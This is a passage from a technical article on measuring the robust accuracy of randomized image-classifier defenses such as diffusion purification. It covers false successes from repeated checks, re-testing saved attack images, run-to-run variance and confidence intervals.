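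It doesn't show that correct gradients always remove the dilemma. The gradients in the example with two models and two numbers are exact, yet averaging them still leads to a point that fools neither model. The any-of-10 results are also less one-sided than the majority-vote results. Against the first defense, DiffHammer failed on 26 images and the standard attack failed on 44. Kassis and colleagues attribute differences of this kind to random variation, but 18 images out of 256 is a large difference to explain that way. A more likely reason is that the two rules favor different attacks. An attacker who needs one error in ten draws can concentrate on the draws that are easiest to fool, while an attacker who has to beat a majority vote usually needs to fool about half of them or more.

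## False successes from checking many times

An attacker facing a randomized defense has to keep checking whether the current image fools the classifier, and the defense draws new random numbers for each check. With enough checks, the classifier will eventually give a wrong label, even if the changes to the image didn't cause it.

Suppose a defense gives the wrong label in 1% of draws on an unaltered photograph. An attack takes 100 steps, runs ten draws after each step and stops at the first wrong label. Because of a bug, it never actually changes the photograph. Since an image survives $m$ independent draws with probability $(1-p)^m$, the chance of at least one error is

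$$1-(1-p)^m.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $m = 1{,}000$, this is $1 - 0.99^{1000} \approx 0.99996$. Although the attack does nothing, it would report success on all but about one in 23,000 such photographs. On average, the first error comes after 100 draws, at around the tenth step.

| Error chance per draw | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
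| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A working attack does change the image, so the error chance differs from step to step. If $p_t$ is the error chance of the image after step $t$, the chance of at least one error in $T$ steps with ten draws each is

$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-p_t)^{10}.$$

Success under this rule means only that one of up to 100 images was misclassified once. The defense may still classify the image the attacker saves correctly nearly every time, as it does in 99 of 100 new draws in the example with the bug.

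### Stopping early and keeping the best

Published evaluations of diffusion purification do check this often. Kassis and colleagues run ten draws after each of up to 100 steps and stop at the first success, so their any-of-10 accuracy can involve up to 1,000 draws per image. Wang and colleagues' published algorithm also runs ten draws at every step and returns the lowest robustness from any step. For a single image under an any-error rule, the robustness at each step is 1 or 0, so one error in any draw makes the result 0. With three restarts of 50 steps, an image may have to be classified correctly in all 1,500 draws to count as robust.

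Taking the minimum over all steps introduces bias, because it favours steps where the random draws happened to go against the defense. Wang and colleagues argue that no information leaks into these checks, because each one uses draws that played no part in making the image. That is true of each step on its own, but it does not remove the bias from taking the minimum.

An attacker who never stops early has the same problem if they keep the image that looked best. Suppose an image has $p = 0.3$ after each of 100 steps, so no step is better than another. The attacker runs ten draws per step and keeps the image with the most errors, which will typically be about seven. New draws on that image will produce only about three errors in ten. Restarts increase the bias, since ten restarts give the attacker ten times as many checks to choose from.

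Majority voting reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a defense classifies an image correctly in 80% of draws, and all its errors give the same wrong label. A vote over ten draws is wrong if at least six draws give that label, which has a probability of 0.6%. If the attacker holds such a vote after each of 100 steps and stops at the first wrong result, they have a 47% chance of reporting a success.

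Noisy checks are still useful for choosing an image. Some steps usually produce better adversarial examples than others, and the image with the most errors in ten draws is more likely to be one of the better ones. But the error count used to select that image is too high on average, so it shouldn't also be reported as the result.

### Running the same rule on unaltered images

The control for these false successes is to apply the same rule to unaltered images. Wang and colleagues did so for any-of-10 accuracy, and these are some of their results:

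| Defense | Test images | Correct in a single draw | Correct in all ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purification defense | CIFAR-10 | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| GDMP, a version that uses the original picture as a guide | CIFAR-10 | 93.26% | 83.79% |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-100 | 53.18% | 26.52% |
| DiffPure | Imagenette | 97.03% | 95.31% |

The no-attack control matters little for Imagenette but a great deal for CIFAR-100, where nearly three quarters of the photographs fail at least once in ten draws without an attack. On CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, DiffHammer lowered DiffPure's any-of-10 accuracy to 22.66%, so about 77 of every 100 photographs failed at least once. About 23 of those would have failed without an attack.

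Kassis and colleagues tested the same defense with the same classifier, also under an any-error rule with ten draws, but they report its accuracy on unaltered images as 89.06%. They explain in an appendix that they always compute this number from a single draw, however many draws they use for the attacked images, so it does not show that the defense was more reliable in their tests. The comparable figure is the 90.98% from Wang and colleagues, and a difference of two points is about what chance would produce with 256 photographs.

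Their reason is that an ordinary user submits a picture once, while an attacker may retry. The 89.06% describes what an ordinary user would experience, but it can't serve as a control for the 17.19% measured under attack, because the drop between the two combines the effect of the attack with the effect of a stricter rule. Their majority-vote results have less of this problem because they also took a majority vote over ten draws on the unaltered images.

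Even the control by Wang and colleagues covers only part of the procedure, since it uses ten draws per photograph while the attack uses ten at every step. A full control would run the whole attack with the step size set to zero. Nobody seems to have done this for these defenses, but a rough calculation suggests it would matter. A beta distribution of error probabilities across photographs can match both of DiffPure's CIFAR-10 results in the table. Under that distribution, only about half of the unaltered photographs would be classified correctly on all of 1,500 draws.

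The BPDA attack left an any-of-10 accuracy of 40.82% at a limit of 4/255. If Wang and colleagues computed this as their algorithm describes, most of the fall from 76.56% could come from the number of checks. DiffHammer's 22.66% at the larger limit is too low for that explanation.

The estimate of one half may be too pessimistic, because it extrapolates from ten draws to 1,500. When Kassis and colleagues raised the number of draws per step from 10 to 128, for up to 12,800 draws per image, accuracy under attack stayed at about 17%. Some images evidently have a near-zero chance of error even under attack, and a beta distribution may include too few of them.

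Some evaluators first remove the images that the defense misclassifies without an attack. If they check each image only once, they still need the control. An image with a 10% chance of being misclassified on each draw passes that check 90% of the time, and then has a 65% chance of being misclassified at least once in the next ten draws.

### How a lucky error can weaken an attack

Chance errors can also make a defense look stronger than it is. AutoAttack has a separate version for randomized defenses, which averages gradients over several draws. The developers of DiffPure noticed that accuracy was sometimes higher under this version than under the one for deterministic models. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traced this to how the program chooses its final image.

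AutoAttack returns either the original image or one of the attacked versions. It accepts an image as adversarial if the classifier gets it wrong in a single evaluation, so against a randomized defense it may settle on an image that was misclassified only by chance.

Suppose an attack could eventually raise an image's chance of being misclassified to 90%, but the chance is only 20% after each of the first five steps. If the program checks the image once after each of these steps, there is a 67% chance that at least one check finds an error. The program then accepts an image that the defense still classifies correctly 80% of the time. The same problem occurs with the original photographs. If 1,000 of them each have a 10% chance of being misclassified, about 100 will fail the first check. The program returns these unchanged, and the defense will classify about 90 of them correctly the next time.

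Counting the lucky error as a success makes the final accuracy too low. Saving the image and testing it again gives a fair estimate for that image, but the image is a poor adversarial example, so the final accuracy is higher than it would be against a better attack.

Liu and colleagues changed the program to evaluate each candidate 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy. This lowered the measured accuracy of all three defenses they tested on CIFAR-10, at a limit of 8/255:

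| Defense | Original AutoAttack | With 20 evaluations | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 62.11% | 56.25% | 55.96% |
| Purification with a smaller diffusion model | 57.81% | 46.88% | 48.63% |
| The same with randomness only in the added noise | 50.20% | 40.62% | 44.73% |

The repaired program took nearly 25 hours on one of the defenses, five times as long as PGD with EOT. Since the results were similar, Liu and colleagues used PGD for most of their other experiments.

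Evaluating each image 20 times makes lucky choices rarer but leaves some noise. If an image has a 50% chance of error, its measured error rate has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The lowest of several accuracies measured this way is still too low on average, so the final result should come from new random draws.

Liu and colleagues describe the 20 evaluations as a way to choose between images, whereas Kassis and colleagues interpreted them as an any-of-20 rule. The results in the table fit Liu and colleagues' description better, because an any-of-20 rule would probably have put the repaired AutoAttack well below PGD.

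Kassis and colleagues applied the any-of-20 rule to DiffPure, measured 30.86%, and attributed the drop from 56.25% to their more accurate gradients. Some of that 25-point drop probably comes from the stricter rule instead.

### Testing the saved images again

Re-validation corrects all of these biases. The attacker may use any number of noisy checks during the search, but must then save the final images and test them, unchanged, with new draws. Du and colleagues make this a separate stage of their MEFA framework, where the evaluator chooses the number of draws per saved image.

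This stage takes little compute because it needs no gradients. For one slow defense, testing an image took 27 seconds, compared with 13 minutes for repeating the standard evaluation. Researchers can also run this stage on images from an attack they didn't design.

Du and colleagues warn in particular against scoring an attack by the first image that produces an error. In one example they plot, the loss was far lower at the first error than it was later, and it levelled off only after about 20 steps. They therefore saved the last image from ordinary PGD. For AutoAttack's version of PGD, which adapts its step size, they saved the misclassified image with the highest loss.

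They then re-tested DiffAttack, an attack on diffusion purification by Kang, Song and Li. It adds a loss at intermediate denoising steps, which is meant to push the purifier off course. Du and colleagues ran it on 510 CIFAR-10 photographs and tested the resulting images with 1 new draw and with 50, averaging the classifier's outputs in the second case:

| Defense | Accuracy in the DiffAttack paper | 1 new draw | 50 new draws |
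|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 46.88% | 55.49% | 61.57% |
| Purification with a discrete diffusion model | 54.69% | 64.70% | 67.65% |

DiffPure's accuracy rose by almost 15 points in total, but lucky errors can't explain all of that. Only the rise from 46.88% to 55.49%, less than nine points, is relevant to false successes. The last six points, from 55.49% to 61.57%, came from averaging 50 draws on the same saved images. Averaging is a different success rule, and it also raised DiffPure's accuracy on unaltered images, from 89.00% to 93.33%.

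Those nine points also have several possible causes. Du and colleagues reran the attack on their own sample of 510 photographs, which gives a standard error of about two points. They also say they fixed problems in earlier implementations, but they don't report how much each fix changed the result.

Du and colleagues' appendices compare the gradient code of DiffAttack and MEFA line by line. DiffAttack approximates the gradient, while MEFA computes it exactly. This helps explain why MEFA is the stronger attack, but not why DiffAttack scored 46.88% in one evaluation and 55.49% in another, because the re-test used DiffAttack's own pipeline.

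Du and colleagues compare the re-test accuracy of 55.49% only with the published figure, so the appendices don't show how much of the gap is due to the implementation. Comparing the re-test accuracy with the accuracy that DiffAttack's code reported during the new run, before the test with new draws, would have measured the effect of lucky errors on the same images.

Other results make it plausible that 46.88% was too low. Wang and colleagues also ran an attack with DiffAttack's extra loss against DiffPure and measured an average accuracy of 57.60% over ten draws. But they used a larger classifier, and Kassis and colleagues found a mistake in their gradients that would have weakened the attack.

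Re-testing doesn't raise every published number, either. Lee and Kim reported 48.28% for their attack, and Du and colleagues measured 50.39% with one new draw. This comparison is also imperfect, because the defended classifier was right on only 80% of unaltered images in the re-test, compared with 90% in the original.

For the discrete diffusion model, the gap may be larger than it looks. DiffAttack reports 100% accuracy on unaltered images, which the defense doesn't reach in the re-test. Kang and colleagues probably left out images that the defense misclassified even without an attack, which raises the accuracy under attack.

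### Attackers who really can retry

An any-of-$n$ rule is still right for an attacker who can retry, provided that $n$ matches the number of submissions the real system allows. Draws that the attacker runs on a private copy of the model don't count toward $n$, because the real system will use different random numbers when it receives the image.

If a login system allows ten attempts, for example, the evaluator should let the attacker search freely, choose one final image and test it with ten new draws. An image that is misclassified on 1% of draws then succeeds 9.6% of the time. Under a rule that checks ten draws at each of 100 steps, the same image would almost always count as a break, although the attacker would have been locked out after the first step.

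Checking at every step is realistic for an attacker who searches on the live system. A spammer might change a picture slightly, submit it to a filter that keeps no record of earlier attempts, and repeat until one version gets through. Each check is then a real submission, so the first error is a real success, and $1-(1-p)^m$ is the actual risk if the changes have no effect. But if the filter already lets the original picture through 1% of the time, the spammer doesn't need adversarial examples, because sending the same picture 1,000 times would almost certainly get it through at least once.

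## Variance across attack runs

Running the same attack twice on the same model and photographs usually gives slightly different accuracies. Researchers report the mean and standard deviation over a few runs. A small standard deviation means that the procedure is repeatable, but the measured accuracy can still be far above the true robust accuracy.

### Why two runs differ

PGD's random starting points can lead two runs to different peaks of the loss, so one may end at a misclassified image while the other does not. Some attacks also make random choices after they start. Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, tries random changes to the image and keeps those that help.

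A randomized defense adds two more causes of variance. The EOT gradient is noisy, so two runs from the same starting point soon diverge. The defense's random draws also vary when the finished images are checked.

Random starts and noisy gradients affect which image the attack finds. The defense's random draws when that image is checked affect only the image's score, so an evaluator can measure their effect separately by saving the images from one run and checking them several times.

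### Mean accuracy and the worst case for each image

Suppose someone attacks a deterministic classifier three times on the same five images:

| Image | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right |
| B | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| C | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| D | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| E | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
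| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

Mean robust accuracy across the three runs is 60%, with a standard deviation of zero. An attacker who keeps the best result for each image has working adversarial examples for B, C, D and E after all three, so robust accuracy on the five images is at most 20%. Picking the run with the lowest accuracy would not reveal this, because every run scores 60%. If all three runs had broken the same two images, the mean and standard deviation would have been the same, but the worst-case accuracy would have been 60%.

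The mean across runs suits questions about the procedure, such as whether another laboratory would get a similar number. The worst case for each image gives a tighter estimate of robust accuracy. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) used both to compare a new type of attention layer with the standard one. It first averaged the attack's success over several runs, then gave the attack three random starts per input. The restarts raised the success rates, but the comparison came out the same way.

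### Published spreads for deterministic models

AutoAttack is very repeatable on deterministic models. Croce and colleagues ran it repeatedly on four models and found a standard deviation of 0.016 percentage points on a CIFAR-10 model and between 0.000 and 0.018 on the other three, which included one for CIFAR-100 and one for ImageNet. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports 0.2 to 0.7 points over three runs of a version of AutoAttack that changes only a few pixels. Those runs may have included retraining the model, which would add variation that doesn't come from the attack.

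Other attacks vary more, even when the model is deterministic. On a robust handwritten-digit classifier, *Square Attack* (2019) reports a standard deviation of 0.1 points with a limit on the change to each pixel and 1.4 points with a limit on the total change. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) tested eleven classifiers, using three seeds, with an attack that uses only the model's outputs. The standard deviation was at most 1.2 points for a single classifier and 0.3 points for the average of all eleven.

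A short formula explains why such a small spread is weak evidence of a thorough attack. Let $s_i$ be the chance that one run breaks image $i$. If the outcomes for different images are independent, the standard deviation of accuracy over $N$ images is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i(1-s_i)}.$$

On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, a standard deviation of 0.016 points is 1.6 images. Ten images that each break in half the runs are enough to produce it. Images that the attack almost never breaks add very little. If 1,000 images each had a 0.1% chance of breaking per run, they would contribute a standard deviation of only 0.01 points, but thousands of restarts would break nearly all of them and lower accuracy by almost ten points.

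Croce and colleagues found that standard AutoAttack missed some of the weakness in k-Winners-Take-All, a defense that Tramèr and colleagues had broken almost completely. AutoAttack left it with 18.50% accuracy, and running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one lowered this to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks.

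### The worst case when the defense is random

With a randomized defense, every additional attack run is another chance for the model to misclassify an image by luck. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) keeps these errors from accumulating over restarts by fixing one set of random noise for all the attacks on an image. However, an image that fails with the fixed noise may be classified correctly with other noise.

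Suppose three runs produce three altered versions of one photograph, which the defense misclassifies in 20%, 50% and 30% of draws. Three ways of combining the runs give three different answers:

- On average over the runs, the defense is right 67% of the time.
- An attacker who knows which version is best will send the second, and the defense is then right 50% of the time.
- If the evaluator checks each version once and counts any error as a break, the photograph survives with probability $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 28\%$.

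The correct worst case is 50%, not the 72% that the last calculation suggests, because no version of the photograph fools the defense in more than 50% of draws. To estimate this rate, the evaluator can use one set of draws to choose the most successful version and a fresh set to measure how often it succeeds.

### Three trials on the same 60 images

Du and colleagues measured how much the checking draws matter in three trials of PGD with EOT against DiffPure. All the trials used the same 60 CIFAR-10 photographs. For each photograph, the defense's answer came from a single draw or from the averaged outputs of 30 or 50 draws:

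| Draws per photograph | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.33% | 56.67% | 58.33% | 54.44% | 5.36 points |
| 30 | 55.00% | 58.33% | 60.00% | 57.78% | 2.55 points |
| 50 | 55.00% | 56.67% | 58.33% | 56.67% | 1.67 points |

Each photograph accounts for 1.67 percentage points of accuracy. Across three trials, the defense got 33, 34 and 35 photographs right with 50 draws, and 29, 34 and 35 right with one draw. Running only the first one-draw trial would therefore have given an accuracy ten points lower than running only the third.

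With averaged outputs, only photographs whose top two labels have almost equal scores still change label. Accuracy on the unaltered photographs likewise varied between 88.33% and 90.00% with one draw and was exactly 90.00% in every trial with 30 or 50 draws.

These standard deviations are very uncertain because each comes from only three trials. If one draw and 50 draws had the same true spread, and the results were independent and normally distributed, a ratio this large would appear about one time in eleven. Du and colleagues also don't say whether each trial repeated the whole attack or only rechecked saved images. If it only rechecked them, the 1.67 points include no variation from random starts or noisy gradients.

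All three trials used the same 60 photographs, so the standard deviation also leaves out the error from using so few, which is several times larger than 1.67 points. In their main experiment, with 510 photographs, Du and colleagues measured 41.76% for DiffPure under PGD with EOT and 50 draws, 15 points below the mean of the three trials. The choice of photographs could explain much of the gap, but the classifiers in the two experiments also differ in size, unless one of the listed names is a misprint.

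### Convergence checks

A convergence check tests whether an attack has had enough computation. The evaluator increases the number of steps, restarts or EOT draws and sees whether accuracy keeps falling. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, did this for steps and draws in an attack on DiffPure. They ran each setting three times on 512 CIFAR-10 photographs:

| Steps | EOT draws per step | Accuracy, with standard deviation |
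|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 45.83% ± 1.27 |
| 200 | 40 | 45.64% ± 1.14 |
| 400 | 20 | 46.16% ± 1.33 |

Doubling either number changed accuracy by much less than the standard deviation, so this attack had levelled off in both. Reaching that point required $200 \times 20 \times 100 = 400{,}000$ calls to the diffusion model per photograph, because the original version of DiffPure takes 100 denoising steps.

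Accuracy that levels off as an attack takes more steps can still fall when the attack also uses more restarts. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) describes an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model whose accuracy only fell from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack took 100 steps. With 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, accuracy was 52.9%, but that test used a subset of 1,000 images, so a point or two of the drop could come from the sample.

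Restarts are the hardest of the three to check, because their effect fades slowly. For a deterministic model, expected accuracy after $R$ independent restarts is the average of $(1-s_i)^R$ over the images, where $s_i$ is the chance that a single restart breaks image $i$. Going from 10 restarts to 11 will barely change this average even when many more restarts would lower it a lot, so comparing 10 with 100 is more useful. At 95% confidence, an image that has survived 20 restarts could still have as much as a 14% chance of breaking in the next one. After 1,000 restarts, that upper bound is 0.3%.

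*Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) used up to 3,000 restarts on a digit classifier and 100 on a CIFAR-10 model. As restarts were added, accuracy kept falling and varied less between repeated evaluations. The paper proposes a new way to find starting points, which first pushes the model's outputs in a random direction. These starts sometimes did worse than ordinary ones on the first restart but better after many, so a comparison based on one restart could have favoured the weaker attack.

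Convergence also does not show what a different attack would achieve. DiffPure's developers reported an accuracy of 71.29% with a standard deviation of 0.55 points, a smaller spread than in any of the three settings that Li and colleagues tried. But the developers' attack used approximate gradients, and the accuracy they reported was about 25 points too high.

### Oscillatory predictive learning

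These checks can be applied to oscillatory predictive learning, a defense that *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* proposed in September 2026. It builds a network from artificial neurons that act like coupled oscillators. Each neuron pulls its neighbours toward a common rhythm, which is meant to keep small disturbances from spreading. The defense is randomized because the oscillators start in random states. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, and then learns to classify.

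The reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 76.63% ± 0.76 at the 8/255 limit, under AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses. The ± 0.76 is the standard deviation over five separately trained networks, so it doesn't measure how much results vary across repeated attacks on one network, or how strong the attack is. Variation across training runs is still useful to know, because seeds can matter a great deal. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found a gap of 83 percentage points in provable robustness between the best and worst of ten seeds.

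The paper also tested the defense with PGD, using five restarts and five EOT draws per step:

| PGD steps | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.80% | 77.90% | 76.51% | 76.10% |

The paper reasonably takes the steady fall as a sign that the gradients are informative, since extra steps often achieve nothing when a defense hides its gradient. The attack still hadn't clearly levelled off after 100 steps, but the last doubling lowered accuracy by only 0.41 points, so more steps alone may not add much. Every run used five restarts and five draws per step, whereas Li and colleagues used four times as many draws per step.

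A simpler attack, which used adversarial examples made for an ordinary network, did better than all of these and reduced the defended network's accuracy to 70.59%. As with thermometer encoding, the transferred images give the tighter bound, so the network's robust accuracy is at most about 71%, not 76% or 77%. Lucky errors are unlikely to have lowered this figure, because the researchers made the images without using the defended network. Combining the two attacks image by image, with re-validation, might lower the bound further.

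The paper acknowledges that accuracy is lower under the transfer attack and that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce it further. It also notes that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left accuracy at 81.81%, as one would expect if the gradient-based attacks work well. The transfer result suggests that they do not, and it is stronger evidence because the transfer attack found errors that the gradient-based attacks missed.

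Sitawarin and colleagues had already found that AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses was even weaker than the standard version against random image transformations, which gave reason to doubt that its bounds are tight. The paper on oscillatory predictive learning nevertheless uses it to place that defense 5.34 points ahead of DiffPure. The comparison gives DiffPure 71.29%, the same figure that Li and colleagues lowered to 45.83%. Both accuracies in the comparison are loose upper bounds, so finding out which defense is more robust would require attacking each one until its accuracy stops falling.

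## Confidence intervals on robust accuracy

Repeated runs on one set of images measure how much an attack's results vary between runs, but not how much they depend on the choice of images. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024), for example, reports means and standard deviations over five runs on a fixed random subset of 512 images. A confidence interval accounts for the choice of images by treating them as a random sample and estimating a range for the accuracy under the same attack across the whole population they came from.

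### From a count to an interval

Suppose an evaluator attacks $n$ randomly chosen images and the defense labels $k$ of them correctly, so the measured accuracy is $\hat a = k/n$. If the accuracy over the whole population is $a$, then $\hat a$ varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. Nobody knows $a$, so the simplest interval, the Wald interval, uses the measured accuracy in its place:

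$$\hat a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n}}.$$

The factor 1.96 gives 95% confidence, meaning about 95% of intervals computed this way, each from a new sample, would contain $a$.

The Wald interval works well for a few hundred images and an accuracy near 50%, but badly near 0% or 100%. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) altered photographs so that commercial AI models would describe a different picture, and succeeded with 97 of 100 on GPT-5. The Wald interval for that success rate runs from 93.7% to 100.3%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reproduces a checklist for authors that warns against error bars that extend outside the possible range, as this interval does. According to the checklist, authors should also state which source of variation their error bars capture.

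Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used the Wilson interval instead, which gives 91.5% to 99.0%. It contains every value of $a$ that is close enough to the measured accuracy, with the standard deviation computed from $a$ itself:

$$|\hat a - a| \le z\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

Solving this for $a$ gives

$$\frac{\hat a + \dfrac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}.$$

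The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids the normal approximation altogether. Its lower limit $a_L$ is the accuracy at which $k$ or more correct labels would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its upper limit $a_U$ is the accuracy at which $k$ or fewer would:

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}a_L^{\,j}(1-a_L)^{n-j} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}a_U^{\,j}(1-a_U)^{n-j} = 0.025.$$

This interval contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy is, but it is usually a little wider than necessary. The Wilson interval's coverage is closer to 95% on average but can fall slightly short for some values of $a$.

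Here is one case in full. Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure on 510 CIFAR-10 photographs with AutoAttack's version of PGD, then tested each saved image with one new draw. The defense labelled 233 correctly, or 45.69%. With $z^2/n = 0.0075$, the centre of the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{0.4569 + 0.0038}{1.0075} = 0.4572,$$

and the second part of the formula is 0.0431. The interval therefore runs from 41.4% to 50.0%. Clopper-Pearson gives 41.3% to 50.1%, so the choice between the two hardly matters here.

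### How many images

The width of the interval depends mostly on the number of images. These are 95% Wilson intervals:

| Images | Interval at 50% accuracy | Width | Interval at 10% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 37.7% to 62.3% | 24.5 points | 4.7% to 20.1% |
| 256 | 43.9% to 56.1% | 12.2 points | 6.9% to 14.3% |
| 512 | 45.7% to 54.3% | 8.6 points | 7.7% to 12.9% |
| 1,000 | 46.9% to 53.1% | 6.2 points | 8.3% to 12.0% |
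| 10,000 | 49.0% to 51.0% | 2.0 points | 9.4% to 10.6% |

Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many images. The last row applies to the full CIFAR-10 test set if the claim is about similar photographs in general. If the claim is only about those 10,000 photographs, testing all of them leaves no sampling error.

Evaluations of diffusion purification mostly use 256 to 512 images, because the attack has to run the whole defense thousands of times per image. Du and colleagues report 13 minutes per image for one slow defense, which adds up to four and a half days for 510 images and would add up to 90 days for 10,000. Kassis and colleagues chose 256 images for the same reason, preferring to use their computation to test more defenses, classifiers and attacks.

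The constraint also applies outside purification. In *STYLEAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested face recognition on 216 pairs of photographs from one collection and 156 from another. They note that the compute needed to generate attacks limits the size of such tests, while running the recognition model takes little compute. Near 50% accuracy, a Wilson interval on 216 pairs extends 6.6 points in each direction, though they call their intervals relatively tight.

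A small test set is enough to detect a large difference in robust accuracy. If a paper claims 71% and an attack leaves 46% on 510 images, sampling error can't explain the gap. But 510 images are too few to show that one defense is two points better than another.

### When no image survives

When an attack defeats every test image, the measured accuracy is 0% and the Wald interval has zero width. The other two intervals don't have this problem, although Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) wrote in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* that no interval can be computed in this case because the sample variance is zero. For 0 correct out of 500, the number of images they used for CIFAR-10, the 99% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0% to 1.1%. For their 200 ImageNet images, it runs from 0% to 2.6%.

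If the true accuracy is $a$, all $n$ images fail with probability $(1-a)^n$. As with ten errors in ten draws, setting this to 5% gives a one-sided limit:

$$a = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model classifies none of 60 attacked images correctly, its true accuracy under that attack could still be as high as 4.9%. With 256 images the limit is 1.2%, and with 10,000 it is 0.03%.

Kassis and colleagues report several results this low. One of their attacks makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels and limits the visible difference instead of the change to each pixel. Under majority voting, it reduced accuracy to 0.00% for three ImageNet classifiers behind DiffPure and to 0.39% for two of the three behind GDMP. Since 0.39% is one image out of 256, this difference doesn't show that either defense is stronger.

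Bootstrap intervals have the same weakness as the Wald interval. The evaluator resamples the recorded results many times, with replacement, and measures how much the accuracy varies. If the recorded results contain no correct answers, neither does any resample, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) nevertheless describes the method as reliable even for accuracies near 0 or 1.

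The formula also applies when the attack never succeeds. Three of the older attacks that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested on Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on all 100 pictures, but their true success rates could still be as high as 3%.

### Images and draws

For a randomized defense, the evaluator also has to decide how many draws to run on each attacked image. Let $p_i$ be the chance that one draw misclassifies attacked image $i$, and let $c_i$ be the share of correct labels in $m$ fresh draws on that image. Two things make $c_i$ vary. Some images are easier to classify than others, and even for one image the result depends on the random numbers. The variance of $c_i$ is the sum of the two parts:

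$$\mathrm{Var}(c_i) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p)}_{\text{between images}} + \underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{m}}_{\text{between draws}}.$$

The second part contains $p(1-p)$ because that is the variance of a single draw with error chance $p$, and averaging over $m$ draws divides it by $m$. The measured single-draw accuracy is the average of $c_i$ over $N$ independent images, so its variance is

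$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat a) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{m}\right).$$

The variance of measured robust accuracy has two parts, one from the choice of test images and one from the defense's randomness. Testing more images shrinks both parts, but taking more draws per image shrinks only the second. With one draw per image, the parts add up to exactly $a(1-a)/n$, the ordinary variance of a measured proportion, where $a$ is the robust accuracy and $n$ is the number of images. A Wilson interval based on one fresh draw per image therefore already accounts for the defense's randomness.

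How much extra draws help depends on how the errors are distributed. The table uses the three pairs of error chances from the earlier comparison of success rules, now with each value applying to half of a large population of images. Single-draw accuracy is 55% in every row, and the entries are standard errors in percentage points:

| Values of $p$ | 256 images, 1 draw each | 256 images, 10 draws each | 256 images, 100 draws each | 2,560 images, 1 draw each |
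|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.6 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.45 for all | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 0 and 0.9 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

If all images have the same chance of error, an extra draw reduces the standard error as much as an extra image does. Extra draws barely reduce it when the defense is almost always right on some images and almost always wrong on others. In the last row, the standard error stays at or above 2.8 points however many draws are used, but using ten times as many images reduces it to 1.0.

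If draws were the only cost, the best plan would be to run one draw on each of as many images as possible. But every new image needs a new attack. If attacking one image costs as much as $C$ draws, the most precise result for a fixed amount of computation comes from

$$m = \sqrt{C\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}}$$

draws per image. Du and colleagues' attack takes 100 steps with 20 draws each, so $C$ is at least 2,000. The formula then gives about 140 draws for the first row of the table and about 20 for the last. The 50 draws they used to test saved images would therefore be a reasonable number for measuring single-draw accuracy too, and cost little compared with the attack.

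### Why draws don't count as images

Draws on the same image tend to give the same result, because they all depend on how vulnerable that image is. An evaluator who runs 100 draws on each of 256 images has 25,600 labels, but in the last row of the table these contain about as much information as one label for each of 312 different images. The correct standard error in that row is 2.8 points. Putting $n = 25{,}600$ into the formula gives 0.3 points, which would make the interval nine times too narrow.

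*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same mistake in tests of language models, where several questions often refer to one passage of text. It recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for the agreement within each group:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{images}}\;\sum_{i<j} d_i\,d_j.$$

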